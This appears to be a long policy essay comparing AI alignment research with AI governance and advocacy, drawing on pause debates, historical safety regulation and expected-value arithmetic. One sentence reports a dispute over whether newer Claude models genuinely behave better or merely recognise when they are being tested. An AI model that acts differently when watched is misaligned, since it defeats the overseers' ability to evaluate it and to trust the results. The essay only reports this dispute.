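Mowshowitz accepts that Plan A will probably fail and that many good outcomes would come from Plan C, and calls this Alexander's best point. He also agrees that extreme versions of SURA could damage Plan C. He expects reasonable versions to help both plans on balance, but admits that the direction of the effect is unclear. His main objection is that the burden of proof falls on people who are helping to build something that might kill everyone, and that they need a very good reason not to stop.

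Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies more practically that Alexander attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. A company could stop developing more capable models, move those staff to alignment and existing products, and resume training if nobody else followed. That would avoid most of the losses Alexander fears, but the company would still lose part of its lead and would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others were following its example. Irving thinks companies are bad at acting on such evidence, so he considers it no easier to get a company to promise to pause if others do than to get it to pause.

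In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin objects to Plan C itself, which he describes as careful companies racing to widen their lead, pausing just before AI becomes dangerous, and releasing an aligned system at the last possible moment. He says this amounts to the same thing as the nationalist case for racing, because both sides say they are the good ones and must get there first.

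Buterin uses an idea from Alexander's own earlier writing, that logical debate is an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right, while violence works equally well for everyone. Racing is symmetric, because any company can believe it is the careful one. If they all act on that belief, the race speeds up.

Alexander replied that his first choice was still a pause by everyone, and his second a pause among the careful companies. He opposed asking the better side to surrender after bargaining had failed. He would not ask Ukraine to give up because war is evil, or a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026) quotes this reply and offers different comparisons. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens raises an army to overthrow it first,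 promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens' army or arrest it too.

The two sets of analogies differ in what happens if the better side wins. Ukraine's victory would not endanger Ukrainians, but a careful company's superintelligence might kill everyone, including the people who built it. Alexander's comparison is better if careful developers could probably control what they built, and Pace's is better otherwise. The disagreement about advocacy is therefore largely about whether alignment will work in time.

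### Too much regulation or too little?

In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace calls the stakes of over-regulating AI "minuscule" compared with those of under-regulating it. She includes badly designed rules in this, since she thinks they will very often just slow AI down by accident. She also thinks a society that stopped AI would be unlikely to forget about it for very long, and compares the worry about never restarting to a person on fire who refuses to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. In her view, involving the public is also less dangerous than many people fear.

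Her argument is persuasive about delay. If superhuman AI would bring great benefits, people could still have most of them a few years later, whereas nobody could reverse an extinction. Some people would still die because of the delay if AI could have cured diseases sooner. But her argument does not cover bad rules that fail to slow AI down. A federal law that cancelled state rules without replacing them would be a mistake that raises the risk of extinction rather than delaying the benefits. So would a restriction that stopped only the most careful developers.

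### Comparing the harms

| Way to backfire | Possible size | Can anyone undo it? | When would people notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research speeds up investment | From a week or two to many months | No, the lost time is gone | Years later, and only roughly |
| Research makes misuse easier | Up to a catastrophe, if the model is capable enough | A company can restrict its own model but cannot recall one that people have downloaded | Soon after an attack, much later for secret surveillance |
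| Research gives false assurance | Up to permanent loss of control | Yes before release, perhaps not afterwards | Possibly only once the model does harm |
| Research lends companies talent and credibility | Unclear | Partly, since staff can leave and speak out | Slowly |
| Advocacy provokes opposition or pre-emption | Loss of existing rules | Yes, though a new law may take years | At once |
| Advocacy entrenches poor rules | Mostly delay and cost | Yes, but slowly | Within a few years |
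| Advocacy leaves computing power unused | A sudden jump after a pause | Partly, by limiting chips or restarting slowly | Before the restart, if inspectors count chips |
| Advocacy hands the lead to less careful developers | Up to permanent loss of control | Only if others catch up | Within months, unless the new leader keeps its models secret |

Most of the ways advocacy can backfire are public, and opponents have every reason to point them out. Harm from research can be much harder to notice. For example, people still disagree about whether RLHF shortened the time available for alignment. Among the risks of advocacy, only a change in who leads AI development could be as large and as permanent as any harm from research.

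### Applying the same test to both

Some people who call advocacy risky have examined research just as closely. Christiano published his reasoning about RLHF and gave a numerical estimate of the harm. Alexander, though, applies a stricter test to SURA than to Plan C. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander lists the belief that racing uses up valuable time as one of the assumptions SURA needs. But the time that careful companies use up by racing is a drawback of Plan C whether or not anyone supports SURA, so the same calculation should include it.

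Estimates of harm also depend on whether people count the effect of one person or of everyone who thinks the same way. Christiano's two-week estimate excludes progress that others would have made anyway. By that method, a single alignment researcher who quits in protest also does very little harm, because the company can hire someone else. Alexander instead asks what would happen if all the careful companies and staff stopped. By that method, RLHF looks much worse, because many of the people who would have developed it anyway were also worried about AI risk. Either method is defensible, but using the first for research and the second for advocacy makes research look safer than it is.

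Ngo recommends that people in both alignment and governance always choose as if they were deciding for a much larger group. He is more enthusiastic about the movement to pause AI than about most alignment research, but he doubts that its members think clearly enough about politics to be sure of doing good. He thinks they do not reliably distinguish strategies that would concentrate power in a dictator's hands from those that would not. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he also asks them to consider how their campaigns affect the culture of AI safety, though he too would like AI development to go more slowly.

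## In past dangerous technologies, did technical fixes or rules do the work?

Forecasts about alignment research and AI governance are largely guesswork, but we can check the record of older dangerous technologies. People have also believed before that engineering is the surer way to deal with such technologies.

### Weinberg's technological fix

According to *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018), the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the term "technological fix" in 1965. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), Weinberg argued that social problems are hard because many people have to change their behaviour, whereas technical problems need far fewer decisions. He gave the example of the Manhattan Project, which was relatively simple to organise once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic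 energy. Weinberg therefore looked for inventions that would remove a social problem, or make it easier, without changing anyone's attitudes. He also praised the campaigner Ralph Nader's remark that a safer car was a "quicker and probably surer" way to reduce traffic deaths than teaching people to drive carefully.

This is close to the argument for putting alignment research ahead of governance, but Weinberg was comparing engineering with persuading millions of individuals. Only a few companies build frontier AI, so by his reasoning a rule for them should be one of the easier social changes. Nader's remark also assumed that the car industry would adopt the safer car.

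Weinberg was too confident about the engineering as well. He had "little doubt" that huge nuclear desalination plants would be built on dry coasts within 10 to 20 years, and they were not. But he conceded that technical fixes tend to be incomplete, that they often replace one social problem with another, and that technology would never replace social engineering. He thought technology's greatest contribution might be to give society more time to change. In AI the roles are usually reversed, since supporters of a pause want politics to give engineers more time.

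### When do fixes work?

In 2008 Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson published three rules in *Nature* for recognising problems that a technological fix can solve. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises them:

1. The technology must contain most of the cause and effect that links the problem to its solution. Vaccines work reliably even in a badly run health system.
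2. People must be able to judge the results by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research is most likely to be decisive when it improves a standard technology that already works, instead of looking for the theory behind a problem.

Their contrasting example is teaching children to read. Despite much research, no method has become dominant, and there is no compelling evidence that results have improved, even over a century.

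Work on current AI models fits the third rule fairly well. Developers have steadily improved a standard process of pretraining followed by RLHF or similar methods. Vaccines also began with trial and error and folk wisdom, which is somewhat encouraging for people who improve existing methods and less so for those who, like MIRI, looked for new foundations.

Alignment does worse on the other two rules. A vaccine protects whoever receives it, but RLHF trains a model only towards a stand-in for what developers want. The results are also open to dispute. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree over whether newer Claude models behave better or merely recognise when they are being tested. There is no comparable uncertainty about a vaccine that has ended an epidemic.

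For superhuman AI, researchers have no working technology to improve and no agreed way to judge success. Sarewitz and Nelson say that in such cases people should present research as exploration that may succeed only in the long term, "with a significant chance of failure".

Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) call these rules a broad heuristic and suggest using them to screen technologies within a wider process of choosing policies. The third rule would have counted against the first vaccine, which had no earlier vaccine to improve on. An alignment breakthrough could be a similar exception.

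### Steam boilers

Steamboats prompted the first US federal safety regulation. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* dates the first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat to 1816. In 1817 Philadelphia's city council set up a panel, which recommended pressure tests and a second safety valve, locked to prevent tampering. The state legislature ignored the panel, and Congress did not require a locked valve until 1852.

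Research on boiler explosions was slow to reach the people who needed it. In 1830, after one near Memphis killed about 60 people, the US Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, to study the causes. Its researchers blew up boilers in a quarry. They also found that pressure fell when water entered an overheated boiler, which disproved a popular theory that the water flashed into explosive steam. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, report that the institute printed only 500 separate copies of its findings. Confusion continued until at least 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a report with long abstracts of the study.

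Congress passed its first safety law in 1838, after the steamboat *Moselle* exploded and killed about 150 people. The law required inspections but gave inspectors no criteria, and an inspector's only income was the $5 that the boat's owner paid each time. The 1852 law was much stronger:

- Inspectors tested each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure.
- No boiler could work above 110 pounds per square inch.
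- Inspectors licensed engineers and pilots.
- Boats had to have a locked safety valve and an adequate water supply to the boilers.

Langlois and colleagues estimated how far people travelled by steamboat on the western rivers, which makes it possible to compare the risk over time. The table averages their yearly rates.

| Years | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
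|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 44 | 238 |
| 1833–37 | 23 | 221 |
| 1839–43 | 10 | 83 |
| 1848–52 | 8 | 105 |
| 1853–60 | 2 | 28 |

The rate of steamboat boiler explosions had fallen by about four-fifths before the 1852 law. Langlois and colleagues credit gradual improvements by boilermakers and engineers, and suggest that more concentrated ownership may have helped. One invention, the "doctor pump", dealt with a common cause of explosions. The pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped when the boat did. At a dock the crew kept the fires burning, the water level fell, and the exposed metal weakened. The doctor pump worked while the boat was stationary, and it became common in the years just before the law.

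Langlois and colleagues then tested the effect of each law, controlling for the existing trend, the age of the fleet and crowding on the boats. The 1838 law had no measurable effect. Explosions halved soon afterwards, but the existing trend would have produced roughly the same drop.

The 1852 steamboat law had a large effect. Multiplying the yearly rates by traffic gives about 16 explosions and 238 deaths in 1852, compared with 5 explosions and 10 deaths in 1853. If the earlier trend had continued, the 1853 explosion rate would have been more than four times higher. By 1860, the actual rate was only 42% below that trend. The law therefore seems to have brought forward some safety improvements that steamboat builders would have made later anyway.

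Langlois and colleagues also suggest that the government's research may have mattered more than its rules, but they did not test this. Rules can also promote a bad invention. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) traces the failure of Evans's patent safety guard, which the Treasury introduced under the 1852 law.

Factory boilers had no such law, and 170 boilers exploded in the United States in 1880, killing 259 people, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. Insurers and manufacturers responded before governments did. According to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*, a boiler insurance company developed the first shared standards in 1888, and the manufacturers' association adopted them the next year.

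Boilers were also becoming more powerful. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, says that typical pressure rose from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890. In 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts published boiler rules in 1908, and the society issued a national code in 1915, dated 1914. Some boiler makers opposed the code, and one complained of "propaganda" for state control.

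ASME's boiler code became binding when states wrote it into law, as 49 of the 50 eventually did. At first, requirements differed between states, and one boiler carried 22 stamps to satisfy them all. From 1919 a national board of inspectors worked towards a single code and stamp, without a federal law overriding the states. ASME calls the later safety record outstanding. This is plausible, but ASME is judging its own code and gives no accident rate.

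### Car safety

The danger of cars was obvious by 1924, when Herbert Hoover, then US commerce secretary, called a national conference on road safety. In 1959 Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt, designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin, and let other manufacturers use the patent free. Congress passed a vehicle safety act in 1966, the year after Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, and federal rules required belts in new cars from 1968.

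| Year | US deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|
| 1923–27 | 18.2 |
| 1943–47 | 10.5 |
| 1957 | 6.0 |
| 1967 | 5.5 |
| 1977 | 3.4 |
| 1987 | 2.6 |

These figures, which Langlois and colleagues took from the National Safety Council, look rather like the steamboat record. Deaths per mile had fallen by about 70% before the federal rules took effect. But the decline had slowed to less than 1% a year from 1957 to 1967, and it averaged almost 5% a year over the next decade.

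The law was only part of the reason for this. The United States also lowered its speed limits in 1974 after an oil crisis, and it was still building safer highways. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the new standards had saved no lives on balance because protected drivers took more risks. Later research generally found that this effect was much smaller.

Belts also show how little a fix can achieve when people don't use it. By the early 1980s most American cars had belts, but only about 14% of people wore them. According to the US road safety agency, NHTSA, a lap and shoulder belt cuts the risk of death for someone in the front seat of a car by about 45%. If belt wearers are as likely to crash as anyone else, the share of front-seat deaths that belts prevent is:

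share prevented = share of people wearing belts × 45%

Seat belts prevent about 6% of those deaths when 14% of people wear them, and about 40% when 90% do, which is roughly the US level in recent years. Most of the possible benefit therefore depended on getting people to wear belts that were already in their cars.

In 1984 New York passed the first state law requiring adults to wear seat belts. That July the federal government had announced that carmakers would have to fit airbags or other automatic protection unless states with two-thirds of the population passed belt laws. Carmakers, who did not want to pay for airbags, then lobbied for belt laws, and other states followed New York. Belt use rose to around 50% by 1990.

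Nader and Weinberg were right that changing the car worked more reliably than asking people to drive carefully. But it took laws to make carmakers fit seat belts, and further laws to make drivers wear them.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. CFCs were relatively easy to replace in spray cans because other propellants and pump sprays already existed. Many Americans stopped buying CFC sprays, and the United States banned most of them in 1978.

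CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam because the obvious substitutes were expensive or unproven. DuPont, the largest producer, looked for substitutes in the 1970s but dropped the work around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely. It started again in 1986, after British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica and governments resumed talks.

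Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it took effect in 1989. It required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. As substitutes improved, governments tightened the protocol. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and in 1992 they agreed to end most production in rich countries by 1996. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that had not joined, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change.

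Ozone-depleting chlorine in the lower atmosphere peaked in the 1990s and has since declined. CFCs last for decades, so scientists do not expect ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level until about 2066. The Montreal Protocol, which limits CFCs, is probably the best precedent for people who want an international agreement on AI. It shows that governments can adopt a rule before a technical fix is finished. DuPont had little reason to pay for CFC substitutes until it expected limits.

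The CFC precedent has some weaknesses. A few large chemical companies made most CFCs and could sell the replacements instead, but a company that stopped developing superhuman AI would have no obvious substitute to sell. Some of the CFC replacements also turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed in 2016 to reduce. This illustrates Weinberg's warning that fixes create new problems.

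### Recombinant DNA

Biologists learned in the early 1970s to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Some feared that altered bacteria could escape and cause disease, and in 1973 participants at a conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the danger. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on how work could resume.

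Scientists working with recombinant DNA in the 1970s wanted containment that matched the risk of each experiment. Sealed laboratories were one way to provide it, and weakened bacteria were another. Roy Curtiss and colleagues created a strain of *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, that needed nutrients it would not find outside the laboratory and that bile salts would kill. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) published guidelines that called for riskier experiments to use bacteria so weak that fewer than one in 100 million would pass on the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. The NIH certified Curtiss's strain for those experiments the same year.

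The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA bound only researchers with NIH funding, although companies generally followed them too. NIH relaxed them from 1978 as scientists became more confident that most of the work was safe. Nobody has traced an outbreak of disease to these experiments, but the danger may have been small anyway, so it is unclear how much harm the precautions prevented.

Of the four cases, this is the only one in which people restricted a technology before it had hurt anyone. It was also the fastest, taking about three years from the first public warning to the guidelines. The scientists knew one another, the government paid for much of their work, and few companies had money at stake. Frontier AI now differs in all three ways.

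### Fixes that waited for rules, and rules that waited for fixes

| Case | Danger recognised | Fix existed | Rule bound | Harm fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | 1816 | Locked valve and pressure test proposed in 1817 | 1838 (weak), 1852 | Gradually from the 1820s, sharply in 1853 |
| Factory boilers | By 1880 | Shared standards in 1889 | 1908 in Massachusetts, later elsewhere | During the 20th century |
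| Cars | 1924 | Three-point belt in 1959 | 1968 for fitting belts, from 1984 for wearing them | Gradually from the 1920s, faster after 1967 |
| CFCs | 1974 | 1970s for sprays, about 1990 for refrigerators | 1978 for US sprays, 1989 internationally | Chlorine peaked in the 1990s |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | Weakened bacteria in 1976 | 1976 | No known harm |

Fixes often went unused, or nearly so, until a rule came. That took 35 years for the locked safety valve and about 19 for shared standards for factory boilers. Carmakers had to fit the three-point belt after nine years, and the first state made people wear it after 25. But boat owners adopted the doctor pump without being ordered to. The pump saved time by letting a boat keep up steam at the dock more safely, while a locked valve stopped the crew from raising the pressure. People tend to adopt safety devices that help them do what they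 already want, as AI companies did with RLHF.

Rules also tended to pass when they had become cheap to follow. Western steamboat owners supported a new law in 1852 partly because the government would pay for inspections, seat belts cost carmakers far less than airbags, and substitutes for CFC sprays were already available. The limits on CFCs in refrigerators and the guidelines on recombinant DNA are exceptions, since both came before the fixes were ready and gave people a reason to produce them.

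The clearest evidence that technical fixes and rules need each other comes from periods with only one of them. From 1838 to 1852, steamboats were subject to a rule without a technical standard, and it made no measurable difference. From 1968 to 1984, cars had seat belts but almost no adults had to wear them, so the belts achieved a fraction of what they could have. Today's AI policies have some of the faults of the 1838 law. California's SB 53 lists the topics that a developer's safety plan must cover but does not say how safe its models must be, and under the White House Accord companies will hire their own auditors, much as steamboat owners paid their inspectors. Buck Shlegeris expects companies to neglect about 40 fairly easy safety measures, which is more like the seat belt problem, where a fix was available but often went unused.

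These precedents are much less encouraging about speed. Rules that worked came about 36 years after the danger was first recognized for steamboats, 44 years for cars and 15 for CFCs. Of these rules, only the recombinant DNA guidelines came fast enough for the shortest AI forecasts. Even the 1978 ban on CFC sprays took four years, although cheap alternatives existed. Better engineering sometimes reduced risk earlier, but it also took decades.

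### Technologies that people chose not to build

In all four cases, people made a technology safer or replaced it, but they have also abandoned technologies altogether. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) gives examples. Countries undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust" weapons. The physicist Edward Teller's proposed bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built.

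Belief in a rule can hold back a technology even if the rule doesn't exist. According to Maas, people in England neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is, because weapons that nobody built are much less well known than those that somebody did. People also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked. Maas has compiled about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, though many still need analysis.

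Some of the examples are weak evidence of restraint. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a preference for petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring, but the electric cars' limited batteries were surely a large part of the reason. Nuclear-powered aircraft were abandoned partly because of cost. Most countries that considered the bomb gave it up, but nine still have it. If a single misaligned superhuman AI could take control, restraint by most developers would not be enough.

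Maas is cautious about AI for other reasons. Past restraint was easier when a technology had a long and uncertain path to completion with no profitable uses along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. AI companies earn money at each step, and no single institution controls the field. In 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, he judged public aversion to AI weak or absent, but of the three conditions, this one has probably changed the most since then.

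### What these cases cannot settle

The four cases were chosen with hindsight, which favours cases where someone eventually found a fix and passed a rule. Climate change has gone much worse. Scientists have warned about it for decades, clean energy has become cheap and many countries have laws on emissions, yet the world still emits far more greenhouse gas than it did when the warnings began. Including such failures would make both engineering and regulation look less reliable.

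These estimates also lack a proper comparison group. Langlois and colleagues could not observe the 1850s without the steamboat law, so they had to project the earlier trend forwards and assume it would have continued. Estimates for cars have the same problem, with more changes happening at once.

People also learned about most of these dangers from accidents. *Invention & Technology* counts 185 steamboat explosions on western waters in about three decades, and each left survivors, wreckage and other boats to learn from. Governments could strengthen the Montreal Protocol several times because the ozone layer thinned slowly. Biologists began with small experiments and relaxed their precautions as they gained experience. If superhuman AI allows no second try, people could not improve either the technical methods or the rules after the failure that mattered most.

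## Should effort go to the surer bet at all?

Someone deciding what to do next year needs to know the marginal value of their effort, meaning how much one more unit of effort would change the chance of a good outcome. Even a perfect record of past technologies would only help to show which field has the better odds, and extra effort may do more good in the other field. If alignment research were already 99% certain to succeed, everyone who joined it from now on could together raise its chance of success by at most one percentage point.

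### What one more person adds

The value of extra effort depends partly on how neglected a problem is, meaning how little money and how few people it already has. Suppose each doubling of a field's workforce raises its chance of success by five percentage points. In a field of 1,000 people, one more person adds about 0.007 points. In a field of 50, one more adds about 0.14 points, 20 times as much, even if the larger field is far more likely to succeed.

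Sure bets also tend to be crowded. *Hits-Based Giving*, a statement of principles from the large philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, argues that an idea with strong evidence, expert agreement and obvious appeal probably has plenty of money already. But in 2016 the same funder, then called Open Philanthropy, warned that people who back exciting projects nobody else supports may end up with the ones that others sensibly rejected. For example, very few AI safety organisations work on the UN, which could be an opportunity or a sign that the UN has little influence over frontier developers.

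A newcomer may also take a job that someone else would have done equally well. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, argues that refusing an alignment job at a frontier developer in protest changes nothing, because someone just as good will take it and won't care about existential risk. This is a fair reply to the boycott, but it also means that a worried applicant who accepts the job adds only what the replacement would not have done. Halberstadt suggests choosing research that could plausibly apply to superintelligence, influencing decisions from inside, and resigning publicly if the company crosses a line. The last two are ways of influencing a company, which is closer to governance than to research.

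A person's aptitude for each field can matter more than how the fields compare on average. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman thinks a treaty would do far more for safety than better theory, but he works on theory. That is reasonable for a Fields medallist with no obvious advantage in diplomacy. If an average hour of governance work is worth three average hours of alignment work, someone who is ten times better than average at alignment theory and only average at governance should still choose theory. Coefficient Giving looks for strong track records when it backs unproven ideas, and calls the link between past and future performance one of its most consistent findings. Newcomers rarely have a record in either field, so a short trial of each may be more useful to them than any estimate of each field's odds of success.

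Failed work can be useful too, if it fails early. Suppose a research idea has a 10% chance of working and takes ten years to carry out, but the first year shows whether it is hopeless. A researcher who drops hopeless ideas after a year spends 1.9 years on each idea on average, so ten years of work can test about five ideas instead of one. ARC's bet has some of this advantage, because its researchers expect to find out fairly soon if it is failing. MIRI's 2017 project taught outsiders much less, because MIRI kept most of it private. Policy failures can also be instructive. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Senator Wiener knew what the governor would not sign, and a narrower bill became law a year later.

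### If either is enough, or if it takes both

The best place for extra effort also depends on how the two fields combine. Suppose alignment research has a chance *a* = 0.3 of succeeding, governance has a chance *g* = 0.1, and success in one does not change the odds in the other.

In the first model, either success is enough, so a bad outcome requires both fields to fail:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *g*) = 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.37

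An extra percentage point for alignment matters only if governance fails, which happens 90% of the time, so it adds 0.9 points to the chance of a good outcome. An extra point for governance matters only if alignment fails, so it adds 0.7 points.

In the second model, a good outcome takes both:

*P* = *a* × *g* = 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03

Raising governance's chance of success by a percentage point helps only in the 30% of cases where alignment succeeds, while raising alignment's chance by a point helps only in the 10% of cases where governance succeeds.

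| | Either is enough | It takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good outcome | 37% | 3% |
| Gain from one extra point for alignment | 0.9 points | 0.1 points |
| Gain from one extra point for governance | 0.7 points | 0.3 points |

In the second model governance is the longer shot, yet a point added there is worth three times as much.

The forum post *Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?* uses the first model, arguing that humanity can survive only by aligning superintelligence or never building it. Stuart Russell holds a version of the second. He thinks safe AI is possible but companies will not build it without regulation. Seat belts also fit the second model fairly well, since they did little until laws made people wear them.

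Neither model is exactly right. A cheap technical solution that improved the product might need little help from governments. A global pause could work for a while without any technical solution, but according to the same forum post, it probably couldn't last forever, because poor countries eventually become able to build what only the richest could build a century earlier.

Someone unsure which model is right can combine them. If *w* is the probability that both are needed, an extra point is worth 0.9 − 0.8*w* for alignment and 0.7 − 0.4*w* for governance. The two are equal when *w* is 0.5. With these numbers, anyone who thinks the second model is more likely than the first should add effort to governance, if a point takes the same effort to gain in each field, even though alignment is three times as likely to succeed.

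The models also leave out the time that governance can give researchers. If 1,000 people work on alignment, delaying superhuman AI by one day gives them a combined 1,000 more days of work, which is more than one researcher could do in two years. Hardly anyone will single-handedly delay AI by a day, but a 1% chance of causing a 100-day delay produces the same delay on average.

### What a percentage point costs

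The comparison so far assumes that raising the chance of success by one percentage point takes the same effort in each field. If success in either field is enough, governance is the better use of effort once a point for alignment takes more than about 1.3 times as much effort as a point for governance (0.9 / 0.7). If success in both is needed, alignment is the better use only when a point for governance takes more than three times as much effort as a point for alignment.

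*Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?* roughly compares the costs of funding more alignment research and pausing AI development. It assumes that progress on alignment doubles when the time available doubles, but in its figures progress grows only with the square root of the number of researchers. A pause that doubled the time available might also double the number of trained researchers, so progress would rise by a factor of 2 × √2, or about 2.8. Getting the same progress from money alone would take eight times as many researchers (√8 is also about 2.8), which would mean raising spending on AI safety from $0.2 billion a year to $1.6 billion. By the post's guess, the pause would have to delay the big technology companies by ten years and cost them $5,000 billion.

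By these figures, time is the more powerful input, but money is much easier to get. However, the $5,000 billion is what the companies would lose, while campaigners for a pause would pay only for the campaign. Laws often cost an industry far more than their supporters spent to pass them. The figure better indicates how hard companies would fight. It also appears to be based on spending from late 2024, and the companies have much more at stake now.

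### The case for the sure thing

Someone could accept all this arithmetic and still prefer the surer field. *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), a reply to the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, defends that preference. In its example, a person chooses between two units of utility (a measure of how good an outcome is) for certain and a 50% chance of five. The gamble is worth 2.5 units on average, but the paper argues that a rational person may take the certain two.

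Coefficient Giving disagrees, at least about charity. It treats a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 deaths as no better than one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. In 2016 it said it was open to supporting work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the potential benefit was large enough. It calls this hits-based giving, because a few enormous successes can make up for many failures. One of its examples is the Rockefeller Foundation's crop research, which led to the Green Revolution, credited with saving about a billion people from starvation.

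Pace's argument that talented people should avoid policy and look for high-variance strategies relies on similar reasoning, but the funder's record does not favour research over policy. Its successful long shots include David Baker's work on protein design, which helped earn him a Nobel Prize, and a campaign to relax American zoning rules so that more people could build homes. Its disappointments include research on genetically altering mosquitoes to fight malaria, which has not yet saved lives, and advocacy for pandemic preparedness measures after COVID-19, most of which never got the proposed funding.

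Critics of hits-based giving doubt that anyone can pick the right long shots. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* suggests that a funder who selects badly is doing "random giving" and should expect roughly average results. Historical examples are also biased, because people remember the long shots that worked. Open Philanthropy acknowledged this possibility in 2016. Its successor, Coefficient Giving, suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to favour lower-risk work.

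A project with an estimated 10% chance of success might really have a 1% chance, which would make it a tenth as valuable as it looked. A project that seems 90% certain, and has been tried before, is unlikely to fall that far short of its estimate. This is a good argument for sure bets, but it favours modest projects in both fields, such as a monitoring tool that a company has already agreed to use or a reporting rule that another state has already passed. It gives no reason to prefer work on a theory of aligned superintelligence to work on a treaty.

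### Sure of what?

A person who wants a sure bet might want to be confident that the world will avoid a catastrophe, or that their own work will help to prevent one. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) shows that these aims can conflict. In its example, Evie has $1,000 to give away, which will probably do a modest amount of good if she spends it on global health but will almost certainly achieve next to nothing if she spends it on reducing the risk of extinction. If Evie dislikes the risk of making no difference, she will choose global health. If she dislikes the risk of the world going badly, the case for preventing extinction may get stronger, although Greaves and colleagues say this can go either way.

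They make the conflict precise with a coin toss. The numbers show how good the world is after each choice.

| Choice | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + *x* |

Choice A adds 10 however the coin lands, while B adds nothing on heads and slightly more than 20 on tails. Someone who wants to be sure of making a difference will choose A if *x* is small. But A gives the world an even chance of 10 or 20, and B gives it an even chance of 10 or slightly more than 20, so B is better for the world. The preference for A can be strong. If someone values each difference they make at its square root, they will choose A for any *x* below 20. (The working paper says 2.5, but its formula gives 20.)

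The problem gets worse when several people choose this way. In another example, Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project that saves two lives but does a little harm, or a risky one that saves either four lives or none. Exactly one of the two risky projects will work. Each person prefers the safe project, so together they save four lives and do some harm. If both had taken the risk, they would have saved four lives for certain and done no harm.

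The result is this strong only because one risk cancels the other, but a weaker version applies to many independent long shots. If 1,000 people each take a different project with a 1% chance of success, they can expect about ten successes. If each person instead chooses a project that is fairly sure to help, the group gets about 1,000 small results and probably no large ones.

Greaves and colleagues argue that the desire to make a difference departs from pure benevolence, but not that it is wrong. They also consider whether people might justify it as a way to lead a more meaningful life. The desire is useful in practice too, because someone who insists on seeing results is less likely to spend a career on a theory that no evidence could test.

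Still, this desire may explain part of the appeal of technical work. A researcher can point to a paper with their name on it, while a campaigner can rarely show that a law passed because of them. Research is therefore a surer way to have visible results, but that doesn't make it a surer way to prevent a catastrophe.

### Bets that fail together

The case for spreading effort across several uncertain approaches is stronger for a whole movement than for one person. Greaves and colleagues give the example of Mustafa, who is choosing between two charities that each have a 50% chance of doing no good. If he splits his $1,000, the chance that he achieves nothing falls from 50% to perhaps 25%. But he thinks one charity is slightly better, and $1,000 is too little to run into diminishing returns at either, so splitting also lowers the good he can expect to do. There are enough people working on AI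 risk to run into diminishing returns, so as a group they should divide their effort, even if most of them should not do so individually.

How well this protects people depends on whether the two bets fail together. With the same chances as before, 30% for alignment and 10% for governance, the result varies as follows.

| How the two are linked | Either is enough | It takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Governance succeeds only if alignment does | 30% | 10% |
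| Independent | 37% | 3% |
| The two never both succeed | 40% | 0% |

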